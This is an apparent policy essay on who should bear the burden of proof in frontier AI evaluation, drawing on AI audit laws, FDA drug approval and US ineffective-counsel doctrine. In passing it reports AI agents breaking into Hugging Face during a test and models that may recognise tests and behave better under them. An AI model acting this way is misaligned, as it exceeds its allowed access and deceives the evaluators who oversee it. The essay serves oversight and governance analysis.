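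If the developer hires no auditor, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty provisions don't specifically mention withholding documents from an auditor. The attorney general would have to argue, and normally prove, that an audit done without those documents wasn't the one the Act requires. Even if the attorney general won, the developer would be fined but could keep selling the model.

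New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, both influenced the Illinois Act, but neither requires a yearly independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Both laws rely mainly on what developers disclose about their own risk management, so a developer can comply without any outside evaluation. The voluntary White House Accord doesn't impose a legal burden of proof on anyone either.

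### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors more than developers. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the developer market rates, but they must be free of the developer's control and may not accept a fee that depends on the outcome. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

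Under SB 813, if somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the court a clean report, and the injured person can reply, for example, that the auditor had only three days. The court would then decide how much weight to give the report. That seems sensible, but the court considers the audit only after the harm has happened, and the law creates no presumption for either side.

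The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. METR's October review of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in job talks with the company, would have broken this rule if the law had covered it.

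An earlier, stricter version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced those bans with the rule about current job talks and a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The general ban might still cover a recent employee, but that person can more easily argue that it doesn't apply.

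An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register, and the state can refer it to the attorney general. These penalties give auditors a good reason to disclose their ties. But they don't give the developer much reason to choose a more independent auditor, since the summary lists no consequence for the developer.

### The FRONTIER bill

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

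Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally, and would report at least every six months.

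The bill would require an assessor to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry before it could get a licence. The evaluator would therefore bear a burden of proof before the developer does. Officials would have to decide how strictly to define independence, because a strict definition could exclude organisations that rely on free access to models or on former employees of AI companies.

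The bill's access terms are better than those in Illinois. The developer must promptly provide unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request, and any confidentiality restrictions must be narrow. The assessor sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The report must also describe any important limit on what the assessor could see.

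If an assessor asks for the logs of a company's internal agents and the company refuses for 30 days, each day can count as a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million, for a total of up to $30 million. The government could also order an extra assessment to repeat or check the findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

An assessor would also have a reason to report problems. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. The bill would weaken this incentive by making assessors immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to prevent.

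A critical report wouldn't by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to say how it was responding, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model on grounds of catastrophic risk only if they found that the risk was imminent. The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk fairly broadly, as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

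In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the finding. The order could last up to 45 days. If a developer challenged it, the Secretary would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill doesn't define adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

So the government could make the developer wait for a few weeks while the facts were unclear, but it would still have to prove its case. If the assessor had written "we could not examine the logs", the Secretary might cite that gap as a reason for suspicion, but the bill would not require the developer to respond by proving the model safe.

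The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits, which would probably displace the Illinois requirement. These emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the burden on the Secretary would matter a great deal if Congress passed the bill in this form.

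A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would remove the developer's choice of evaluator, but a testing requirement alone doesn't determine what happens if the results are inconclusive.

### What developers try to prove voluntarily

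Some developers already go further than the laws require. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports are much like safety cases, because they break the conclusion into claims that outsiders can examine. OpenAI has done something similar on a smaller scale by giving Apollo Research four claims about sabotage to check.

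Both companies have therefore accepted something close to a burden of production, but neither has given an outsider the power to decide whether it has met a burden of persuasion. If the evidence for a claim is weak, the developer normally decides what to do about it.

METR's May review accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the support for it. If Anthropic had needed to convince a regulator with its report alone, it should have failed, even though the conclusion was probably right. Under a good rule, the regulator would have sent the report back and let Anthropic add the missing evidence, without treating the failure as proof of danger.

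### How medicines law treats a bad test

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse approval if the company's tests were inadequate to show whether the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to decide. A badly designed trial can therefore lead the FDA to refuse approval even if the trial found no harm.

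Congress put this burden on drug companies in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could then start selling unless the FDA objected within a set period, usually 60 days.

In 1960, an American company applied under that system to sell thalidomide as a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly sent the application back because the safety data were inadequate. She didn't yet know that the drug caused severe birth defects. By the time doctors elsewhere established this, thousands of children had been affected, but few of them were in the United States. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling them.

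In 1960, Kelsey couldn't have proved that thalidomide was dangerous. She could only show that the company hadn't properly demonstrated the drug's safety, but the law let her treat that as a reason to wait. When AISI was unable to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, nobody had the legal power to delay the model because evidence of its safety was missing.

Drug companies pay for most of their own trials, which can bias the results. This is tolerable partly because the FDA sees detailed data, decides whether to approve the drug, and can require the company to do more work. If a regulator could do the same with AI developers, it would matter less who paid the evaluator.

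But a medicine is much easier to test than an AI model. A drug company tests a fixed substance for a particular illness, whereas a model has many uses, may be changed by its developer every few weeks, and may recognise a test and behave better during it. The FDA also has decades of experience judging which trials are good enough, and AI evaluation has no settled equivalent.

Approval before sale would also miss dangers that arise during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was nothing for a regulator to approve for sale. Medicines law has a separate rule for testing. A company normally has to notify the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial.

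### The case against the present default

The essay *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that evaluation organisations have reversed the burden of proof. He says evaluators assume that companies may continue until a third party shows that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks the companies should instead have to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that their research will not kill everyone, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction.

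The essay makes a good point about what evaluators can show. AISI says its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'". If evaluators can find danger but can't certify safety, then a release that follows a clean report rests on the absence of proof, and the public carries the risk of whatever the evaluators missed. The essay also says its author knows of no model that a company has blocked, postponed or restricted before release because of an outside evaluation.

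The essay is less convincing when it blames the evaluators, because they didn't create the default. In most countries, a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, and this applied to AI models before METR or AISI existed. A commenter on the essay makes this point and adds that campaigners have to persuade legislators before any regulator can place a burden on developers. Another commenter argues that evaluators make such laws easier to pass, because a legislature is more likely to require a test if somebody already knows how to run it.

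The two sides are partly talking about different burdens of proof. Campaigners have to persuade a legislature to pass a law, but that law could then require developers to prove each model safe. Drug regulation developed this way. The public had to argue for it, but that is no reason to make patients prove that each new drug is dangerous.

### The case for leaving the burden where it is

Defenders of the default say that no number of tests can show that a model will never help a terrorist or deceive its operators, so no developer could comply with a law that demanded certainty.

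Medicines law avoids this problem by requiring enough evidence rather than certainty. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is still consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. The FDA may approve the drug anyway if its benefits justify that risk. The FRONTIER bill similarly defines acceptable protection as protection that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could try to show that the benefits outweigh the risk, as a drug company does.

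It is harder to say which tests would be good enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework because it relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods don't yet exist. If no available test can meet the standard, making the developer prove safety amounts to a ban until someone invents one. The essay's argument would support such a ban, because it takes the possible harm to be extinction. Someone who expects AI to do limited harm and a lot of good would find the ban absurd. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst outcome could be, and arguments about evidence won't settle it.

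Holding back a safe model for better tests also does harm, because users lose its benefits and a less careful rival may release something worse in the meantime. Drug approval has the same problem, since some patients die waiting for a medicine that turns out to work. These victims are harder to identify than people harmed by a bad drug, so a regulator who fears blame may neglect them. An AI regulator with the power to refuse a model would also be tempted to overlook the people harmed by delay.

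But this argument is about how much evidence to demand and how long to spend collecting it, so it doesn't show that outsiders should have to supply the evidence. The developer can usually answer questions about its own model fastest, so requiring it to produce the records may even shorten the delay. Requiring it to prove safety to a very high standard would be far more likely to delay good models.

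The third defence is that small developers couldn't afford to prove safety, so the rule would protect the biggest companies from competition. A full set of tests and outside reviews could well cost more than a start-up has. Lawmakers can reduce this problem with thresholds. Illinois exempts companies with up to $500 million in revenue from its audit, and the FRONTIER bill reserves continuous assessment for a few very large companies.

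Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had many customers. The FRONTIER bill partly deals with this by letting the Secretary issue emergency orders against any frontier developer, whatever its size. Medicines law gives small companies some help with fees, but they still have to show that their drugs are safe. A similar approach to AI would have the public pay for part of a small developer's evaluation, perhaps through a common fund, while holding equally dangerous models to the same standard.

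## When do courts presume that a defective legal defence did harm?

US medicines law makes the drug company prove its case from the start. By contrast, a convicted defendant in the US who blames his lawyer must normally prove both that the lawyer did poor work and that this harmed the defence (known as "prejudice"). In a few situations, courts presume prejudice, and the defendant only has to prove what went wrong.

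### The ordinary rule

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of crimes the right to a lawyer's assistance, which judges have long understood to mean effective assistance. The Supreme Court set out the usual test of whether a lawyer's help was good enough in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984).

David Washington committed three murders and other crimes in Florida over ten days in 1976. He confessed, and later pleaded guilty against his lawyer's advice. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, the lawyer was experienced but had come to feel the case was hopeless. To prepare for the sentencing hearing, the lawyer talked to Washington and telephoned his wife and mother, but did not look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. He preferred to rely on what Washington had already told the judge about his remorse and money troubles, because new evidence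 would have let the prosecutors cross-examine Washington and call their own psychiatrists. The judge sentenced Washington to death. Washington later collected statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him, along with two reports on his mental state.

To get his sentence overturned, Washington had to show that his lawyer's work fell below "an objective standard of reasonableness". Judges strongly presume that a lawyer's work was reasonable, because a decision that looks foolish after a defeat may have been sensible when the lawyer made it. Washington also had to show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The U.S. Supreme Court defined this as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". It gave no figure, but the probability can be below 50%. If a competent lawyer would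 have had a 30% chance of saving a client from a death sentence, the client might well pass this test.

Washington failed both parts. The justices found his lawyer's choices reasonable and the new evidence too slight to have changed the sentence.

Courts have given several reasons for making the defendant prove harm. The government doesn't control how a defence lawyer questions a witness, so it can't prevent most mistakes. Mistakes also vary too much for courts to say in advance which kinds cause harm, and many cause none. And if judges examined every lawyer's work closely, a conviction would often lead to a second trial about how the lawyer handled the first, and some lawyers might stop accepting assigned cases.

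The appeals court in Washington's case had proposed dividing the burden of proof. A defendant would have to show that his lawyer's errors put his defence at an "actual and substantial disadvantage". The prosecution would then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the errors did not affect the result. The Supreme Court left the whole burden on the defendant. It also told judges to reject a claim for lack of prejudice if that was easier than deciding whether the lawyer had done a bad job, so courts never rule on some bad work.

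Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that proof of harm may be missing because the lawyer was incompetent. If a lawyer never looks for an alibi witness, the court record won't contain what she would have said, and by the time of an appeal she may have died or forgotten. Marshall would have ordered a new trial whenever a lawyer's work fell below the constitutional standard, regardless of its effect. His objection is strong where nobody can reconstruct what a proper investigation would have found. It is weaker in Washington's case, because Washington found the missing witnesses and they had little to add.

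Few defendants win under this test. Eve Primus's *Disaggregating Ineffective Assistance of Counsel Doctrine* (2020) cites a study of 4,000 appellate decisions in which courts found ineffective assistance about 3.9% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show that the test is too strict, because many of the claims may be weak. But according to Cunningham-Parmeter's *Dreaming of Effective Assistance* (2003), most claims fail because the defendant can't prove prejudice, which Marshall expected to be difficult.

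### A lawyer in name only

The Supreme Court had already overturned convictions without asking for proof of harm. In *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), the defendants were seven poor black men accused of raping two white women. The trial judge appointed "all the members of the bar" to represent them, which left no particular lawyer responsible for preparing the defence. In three one-day trials, juries convicted the men and sentenced them to death, as Primus recounts.

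The defendants did have lawyers beside them in court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cronic* (1984) describes one who arrived from Tennessee on the day of trial and said he had not prepared and didn't know the local procedure. The judge told him to go ahead with whatever help the local lawyers would give.

Nobody had investigated the case in *Powell*, so neither the lawyers nor the court could know what an investigation would have found. The justices didn't go through the trial looking for mistakes. Doing so would have missed the main problem, which was that the lawyers never had the information they needed to make good decisions.

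A short deadline did not always lead courts to presume harm. In *Avery v. Alabama* (1940), the judge appointed lawyers three days before a death penalty trial and refused their request for more time. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the witnesses and evidence were nearby, so the lawyers could reasonably prepare in that time.

### Twenty-five days to prepare

Harrison Cronic's case tested the scope of *Powell*. The government accused him of running a scheme in 1975 that moved more than $9.4 million in cheques between banks in Florida and Oklahoma, making the accounts appear to hold money they didn't have. His lawyer withdrew shortly before the trial. On 12 June 1980, the judge appointed a young property lawyer who had never taken part in a jury trial. A week later, the new lawyer said he needed at least 30 days to prepare. The judge moved the trial to 14 July, which gave him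 25 days.

The government had spent more than four and a half years investigating and reviewed thousands of documents. Cronic's two co-defendants testified against him. His lawyer called no witnesses but used cross-examination to show that no written evidence put Cronic in control of the company involved. The jury convicted Cronic on 11 of 13 counts, and he received a 25-year sentence.

An appeals court overturned the conviction without identifying any mistake by the defence lawyer. It inferred that the defence had been inadequate, based on the time available to prepare, the lawyer's inexperience, the seriousness of the charge, the complexity of the possible defences and the difficulty of reaching witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

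The justices thought comparing 25 days with four and a half years was misleading. The government had to find the evidence and build a case that would satisfy a jury beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence only had to answer it. The investigators had also made the lawyer's work easier by sorting the bank records. Nobody disputed that the transactions had happened, so the main question was whether Cronic had meant to defraud the banks. The lawyer's background didn't trouble the justices either, because every defence lawyer has a first trial, and experience with property deals might be more useful in a financial case than experience with armed robberies.

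In *United States v. Cronic*, the Supreme Court named three situations in which a court should presume prejudice. The first is the complete denial of a lawyer at a critical stage of the trial. The second is a lawyer who "entirely fails to subject the prosecution's case to meaningful adversarial testing". The third is a case like *Powell*, where the circumstances make it very unlikely that any lawyer, even a fully competent one, could have given effective help. Cronic's circumstances did not meet that standard, so he had to point to specific errors and prove their effect.

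Courts presume harm because some circumstances are "so likely to prejudice the accused that the cost of litigating their effect" is unjustified. The presumption therefore depends on how often a defect does harm. Suppose 100 defendants stood trial without lawyers, and 95 would have done better with one. Hearings to find the other five would be expensive and unreliable, because judges would have to guess what each missing lawyer would have done. Retrying all 100 would be cheaper. But if another kind of mistake harmed only ten of 100 defendants, presuming harm would mean 90 unnecessary retrials.

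This presumption is conclusive, unlike the rebuttable one that applies to the dry cleaner. Once a defendant proves that he had no lawyer at his trial, the state can't save the conviction by showing that the evidence against him was overwhelming. This is less harsh on the state than it seems, because the defendant normally gets a new trial rather than an acquittal. If the evidence is as strong as the prosecutors believe, they can usually convict him again.

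The government had suggested a different rule, under which courts would presume harm if something outside the lawyer's control had held back the defence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this because a lawyer who runs out of time under a judge's order may still do a good job, and a lawyer who ruins a case through his own disloyalty harms the client just as much.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the government's role more weight in *Strickland*, which it decided on the same day. It explained that the denial of a lawyer is easy to identify, and easy for the government to prevent because the prosecution is directly responsible. The two opinions are compatible if the government's responsibility is a further reason to presume harm where harm is already likely, but can't justify the presumption alone.

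Cronic eventually won on the ordinary test in 1988, when the appeals court found that specific errors by his lawyer had harmed the defence and overturned the conviction again. Because judges had refused to presume harm in 1984, he needed another four years to establish what the first appeals court had inferred from his circumstances. His win doesn't prove that they should have presumed it, since plenty of lawyers could have prepared that case in 25 days.

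### How complete the failure must be

Gary Cone's lawyer presented no mitigating evidence and made no closing argument at the hearing that decided whether Cone would be executed for two murders in Tennessee. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, Olson, Chertoff and colleagues describe the question before the Supreme Court as whether Cone had to prove prejudice under *Strickland* or could rely on the presumption of prejudice in *Cronic*.

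In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), the Court decided that Cone had to prove that his lawyer's failures had harmed him. A lawyer's failure must be complete before a court presumes harm, according to LexPlug's *Bell v. Cone Case Brief*. Cone's lawyer had failed at particular points but had not given up the defence. He had already told the jury about Cone's war service and drug problems, and by making no closing argument he prevented an unusually persuasive prosecutor from replying. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the opinion in *Cronic*, was the only dissenter.

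Defence lawyers still sometimes fail their clients completely. Wood (2021), writing for a federal appeals court, called such failures rare but noted that the Supreme Court has never stopped recognising that they can occur. At Calvin Burdine's 1984 trial in Texas, for example, his lawyer repeatedly let his head sink to his chest, closed his eyes and stayed motionless for ten minutes at a time. The lawyer denied sleeping, but jurors, the judge and the court clerk reported seeing him unresponsive. Burdine was sentenced to death, but a federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2001 (Egnor, 2025, *In the Sixth Round, You Go Down (On Your Sword)*).

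Egnor points out that a slightly better lawyer could have left Burdine worse off. If Burdine's lawyer had stayed awake and made a few obvious objections, he would probably still have lost the case, but Burdine would have had much less chance of overturning the verdict. Strict categories create this problem because courts may presume prejudice when a lawyer does almost nothing, but require the client to prove it when the lawyer does a little. Egnor also worries that some lawyers may fail on purpose to give their clients grounds for appeal. Doing so would risk the client's life, since courts so rarely find that a lawyer failed completely.

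### Conflicts of interest

Lawyers who represent people with opposing interests can do harm that is hard to detect. In *Holloway v. Arkansas* (1978), a judge made one lawyer defend three men charged with robbery and rape, even though the lawyer objected before the trial that their interests conflicted. All three wanted to testify, and he couldn't challenge one client's story to help another without betraying the first.

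The Supreme Court overturned the convictions without requiring proof of prejudice. A lawyer representing only one of these men might have offered prosecutors that client's testimony against the other two in return for a lighter sentence. He might also have told the jury that his client had played the smallest part in the crime. Primus explains that the conflict could have affected such decisions throughout the case. The transcript would not show them as mistakes, because the lawyer would not have made the offer or the argument.

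If nobody objects at trial to a lawyer's conflict of interest, the defendant has more to prove. In *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), two privately hired lawyers represented three men who were accused of the same murders and tried separately. The lawyers called no witnesses at John Sullivan's trial, which came first, and one later said he hadn't wanted to expose the defence witnesses before the other trials. The jury convicted Sullivan, and later juries acquitted the other two. The Court held that a defendant who made no objection at trial must show that an actual conflict "adversely affected his lawyer's performance".

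Showing that a conflict of interest affected a lawyer's work is easier than proving prejudice under *Strickland*. A defendant could win by showing that his lawyer kept a useful witness off the stand to protect another client, without showing that the witness might have changed the verdict. In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court justified this limited presumption partly by the difficulty of measuring how divided loyalties affect a defence. The Court added that lawyers have a duty to avoid conflicts and that trial judges can often discover them early.

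*Mickens v. Taylor* (2002) concerned a lawyer's conflict of interest that a judge should have discovered but didn't. Virginia charged Walter Mickens with murdering a teenager, Timothy Hall. When Hall died, a lawyer was representing him on some minor charges. The judge who dismissed those charges because of Hall's death then appointed the same lawyer to defend Mickens. The lawyer told neither Mickens nor the court that he had represented Hall, and a jury sentenced Mickens to death.

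By five votes to four, the Supreme Court required Mickens to show that the conflict had affected his lawyer's work. He couldn't, and the sentence stood. Presuming harm only when the defendant has objected is reasonable if the defendant knows about the conflict, because an objection warns the judge to look into it. It is much less reasonable for someone like Mickens, who couldn't object because his lawyer had not told him about the conflict. The lawyer also had the best evidence of whether the conflict affected the defence, and a strong reason to deny that it had.

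### When the state must prove that an error was harmless

The rules change when the judge or the prosecutor makes the mistake. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor repeatedly told a jury to treat the defendants' silence as a sign of guilt, which the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court held that to keep a conviction after such an error, a state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The Court reasoned that the side that benefited from the error should bear this burden. California couldn't meet it, so the Court reversed the convictions.

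The choice between the *Chapman* and *Strickland* rules can decide a case. Suppose the jury heard improper evidence, and an appeals judge thinks there is a small but real chance that it affected the verdict. If the trial judge violated the Constitution by admitting the evidence over the defence lawyer's objection, the state loses under *Chapman* because it can't rule out that chance. If the lawyer failed to object, the defendant will probably have to use *Strickland*, and a small chance of a different result may not be enough.

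For some errors, courts don't let the state try to prove that the error was harmless. Lawyers call these structural errors because they affect the framework of the whole trial rather than one piece of evidence. Examples include having a biased judge and denying a lawyer to a defendant who wanted one. If the defendant objects at the time and appeals, the court normally orders a new trial, however strong the evidence of guilt.

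In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the Court gave three grounds for calling an error structural. The violated right may protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct his own defence. The error's effects may be too hard to measure, as when a judge denies the defendant the lawyer he chose. The error may also be one that always makes a trial unfair, as when the judge fails to tell the jury about reasonable doubt. An error can therefore be structural even if it seldom leads to a wrong verdict.

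*Weaver* also limited the effect of calling an error structural. At Kentel Weaver's murder trial, a court officer kept the public, including Weaver's mother, out of a crowded courtroom during two days of jury selection. This violated his right to a public trial, and such a violation is a structural error. But his lawyer wrongly believed the closure was lawful and didn't object. Weaver raised it only years later, as part of a claim that his lawyer had defended him inadequately.

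The Court refused to presume prejudice. Weaver had to show a reasonable probability of a different verdict, or possibly that the closure had made his trial fundamentally unfair, and he showed neither. The majority reasoned that a prompt objection would have let the judge open the doors, whereas a new trial years later would be costly and evidence might have been lost. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that if courts call some errors structural because nobody can measure their effects, it makes little sense to ask a defendant to measure them.

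Breyer is right about errors whose effects nobody can trace. He is less persuasive about a closed jury selection, which may well have had no effect on the verdict. But the decision does have an odd result. Weaver had to bear the burden of proof only because his own lawyer didn't know the law.

### Four kinds of ineffectiveness

Primus thinks courts apply *Strickland* to many cases it doesn't fit. She sorts failures by cause and breadth. A failure is personal if the lawyer is to blame and structural if it comes from the government or the legal system. It is episodic if it affects one part of the case and pervasive if it affects all of it.

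| | Personal | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | The lawyer misunderstands the law and doesn't try to exclude a piece of evidence | The state denies the defendant a lawyer at an identity parade after the indictment |
| Pervasive | The lawyer is drunk or asleep throughout the trial | The judge appoints no lawyer, or the lawyer has far too many clients to prepare |

Primus argues that the two-part *Strickland* test should apply only to personal, episodic failures. Asking whether a lawyer made a reasonable strategic choice makes sense when the lawyer decided not to call a witness, but little sense when the lawyer had seven minutes for the case. Primus reports that some part-time public defenders in New Orleans had that little time because their workload was equivalent to almost 19,000 cases a year.

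She uses "structural" to describe where a lawyer's failure came from, whereas a "structural error" is one that leads to automatic reversal when a defendant raises it properly. A lawyer's absence from an identity parade is structural in her sense, but the state may still be able to show that it did no harm.

This scheme explains the decisions better than a single test does, but borderline cases remain hard. The judge set the deadline in Cronic, so any failure it caused would have been structural, and a lack of preparation could have affected the whole trial. The Supreme Court still declined to presume harm because it thought a competent lawyer could have defended him adequately despite the deadline. So a defendant who blames the system must show how badly it limited his lawyer. Primus accepts that episodic failures can become pervasive as they accumulate, and no formula determines when that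 happens.

### When the whole system is at fault

Some courts have acted before trial, while the harm could still be prevented. Leonard Peart faced charges in New Orleans that included armed robbery, rape and murder. The court assigned Rick Teissier, a public defender who already had 70 active felony cases, to defend him on every charge except murder. In *State v. Peart* (1993), Louisiana Chief Justice Calogero described Teissier's working conditions in detail.

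In the first seven months of 1991, Teissier represented 418 people, an average of about two a day. He entered 130 guilty pleas at clients' first formal hearings on the charges. Clients routinely spent 30 to 70 days in jail before meeting him, and he had at least one serious case scheduled for every available trial date. His office had three investigators for more than 7,000 cases a year and no money for expert witnesses.

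The trial judge declared the funding arrangements unconstitutional and ordered the legislature to pay for more staff. The Louisiana Supreme Court reversed those orders because it thought they went too far. But it found that defendants in that section of the court were generally not getting effective help, and it created a rebuttable presumption that they were not. Each defendant who complained before trial would get an individual hearing, at which the judge would apply the presumption and weigh all the evidence. If the state failed to rebut the presumption and the judge could find no other remedy, the prosecution could not go ahead until the defendant had an effective lawyer.

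Under this rule, defendants didn't have to show that poor representation would change the verdict, which nobody could know before the trial. Calogero noted that a judge can deal with a problem more efficiently at that stage while protecting the defendant's rights. The presumption would last only as long as the conditions did, and it covered Teissier's existing clients who had not yet gone to trial and later clients of the public defender's office in the same section.

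The presumption had to be rebuttable because an excessive workload doesn't make every defence inadequate. By the time the state supreme court ruled, a jury had acquitted Peart of the armed robbery. A defender with too many cases might also prepare one properly by neglecting the others. An individual hearing could show which client had been properly defended, while the presumption spared the rest from having to prove what their lawyer would have done with more time.

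Justice James Dennis dissented because he thought the ruling was too narrow and too drastic. Public defenders elsewhere in New Orleans obviously faced similar conditions, he wrote, but the presumption covered only one section of the court. The ruling also let judges halt prosecutions there, even though the majority had set no clear limits on caseloads. He wanted such limits and a rule like the one Arizona's supreme court had adopted in *State v. Smith* (1984).

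In *Smith*, a county had awarded defence work through a bidding system that ignored lawyers' workloads and experience. The Arizona court inferred that this system produced inadequate representation and gave the county guidelines. If the county ignored them, courts would overturn the resulting convictions on appeal unless the state could prove the error harmless. According to Dennis, the county began paying lawyers by the hour, spent more, and got better representation. Arizona's rule lets trials continue, which protects victims and defendants from long delays, but it may leave someone in prison during the appeal. Louisiana's approach prevents that harm and gives the state a stronger reason to fix the problem quickly, since it can't prosecute until it does.

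New York's highest court allowed an even broader challenge in *Hurrell-Harring v. New York* (2010). Twenty poor defendants from five counties sued the state on behalf of everyone in their position. They said some had no lawyer at their first court appearance, where a judge could jail them, and others had lawyers who were almost never available. The state replied that courts should examine such complaints one conviction at a time under *Strickland*.

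By four votes to three, the court let the case proceed. The majority saw the lack of a lawyer at a critical stage as a denial of the right to counsel, whether or not a lawyer would have changed the verdict. A person who spends weeks in jail because nobody argued for lower bail has been harmed even if he is later acquitted. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the state's system was failing to provide lawyers, which the court did not presume. New York settled in 2014, agreeing to fund lawyers at first appearances and reduce caseloads in the five counties, and later extended the reforms to the whole state.

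The table sets out the main rules, all of which depend on the defendant or plaintiff first establishing the defect.

| Defect | Who must prove what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's mistakes (*Strickland*) | The defendant must prove poor work and a reasonable probability of a different result | New trial or sentencing |
| No lawyer at a critical stage, or no real chance for any lawyer to help (*Powell*, *Cronic*) | The defendant must prove the circumstances, and the court presumes harm conclusively | Usually a new trial |
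| A lawyer who gives up the defence (*Cronic*, *Bell*) | The defendant must prove that the failure was complete | New trial or sentencing |
| A conflict that the judge ignores despite an objection (*Holloway*) | The defendant need not prove any effect | New trial |
| A conflict without an objection (*Cuyler*, *Mickens*) | The defendant must prove that it affected the lawyer's work, but not the verdict | New trial or sentencing |
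| An ordinary constitutional error that the defendant properly raises on appeal (*Chapman*) | The state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless | New trial if the state fails |
| A closed courtroom that the lawyer didn't challenge (*Weaver*) | The defendant must prove a reasonable probability of a different verdict, or possibly fundamental unfairness | New trial if he succeeds |
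| An overloaded public defender's office (*Peart*) | The state must overcome a presumption that the defence is inadequate | Prosecution halted until the defence is adequate, if nothing else works |
| A bidding system that ignores the court's guidelines (*Smith*) | The state must prove that the error was harmless | Conviction overturned if the state fails |
| A statewide failure to provide lawyers (*Hurrell-Harring*) | The plaintiffs must prove the failure, but not its effect on verdicts | Reform of the system |

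## Does the comparison with legal defence hold for AI evaluation?

The courts' reasons for presuming harm when a defendant had no real lawyer suggest an argument about AI evaluation:

1. Some conditions make competent work nearly impossible.
2. Afterwards, people can rarely prove what difference those conditions made to a particular result.
3. The party that benefits from a weak evaluation controls the conditions.
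4. So anyone relying on the result should presume that the conditions harmed it.

In this comparison, the evaluator corresponds to the defence lawyer, the developer to the state, and the public to the defendant, because the public suffers if the evaluation is done badly. "Harm" here means that a proper evaluation might have led to a warning. It doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, just as a court's order for a new trial doesn't mean that the defendant is innocent.

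The argument comparing AI evaluators with defence lawyers seems to be new, though somebody may have made it elsewhere. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies how hard it is to get evidence from AI companies in lawsuits, but it doesn't make this comparison. Without a known court ruling or scholarly work to support it, the argument depends entirely on whether its premises are true of AI.

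### When is competent work impossible?

AISI could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, which is about as close as an evaluation gets to a trial without a lawyer. So the first premise is true of at least some evaluations. It is harder to say where "nearly impossible" begins. Primus cites estimates that public defenders have an average of 59 minutes for each case in Atlanta, 32 in Detroit and seven in New Orleans. Seven minutes is clearly too little, but nobody can say exactly how many minutes would make a defence possible.

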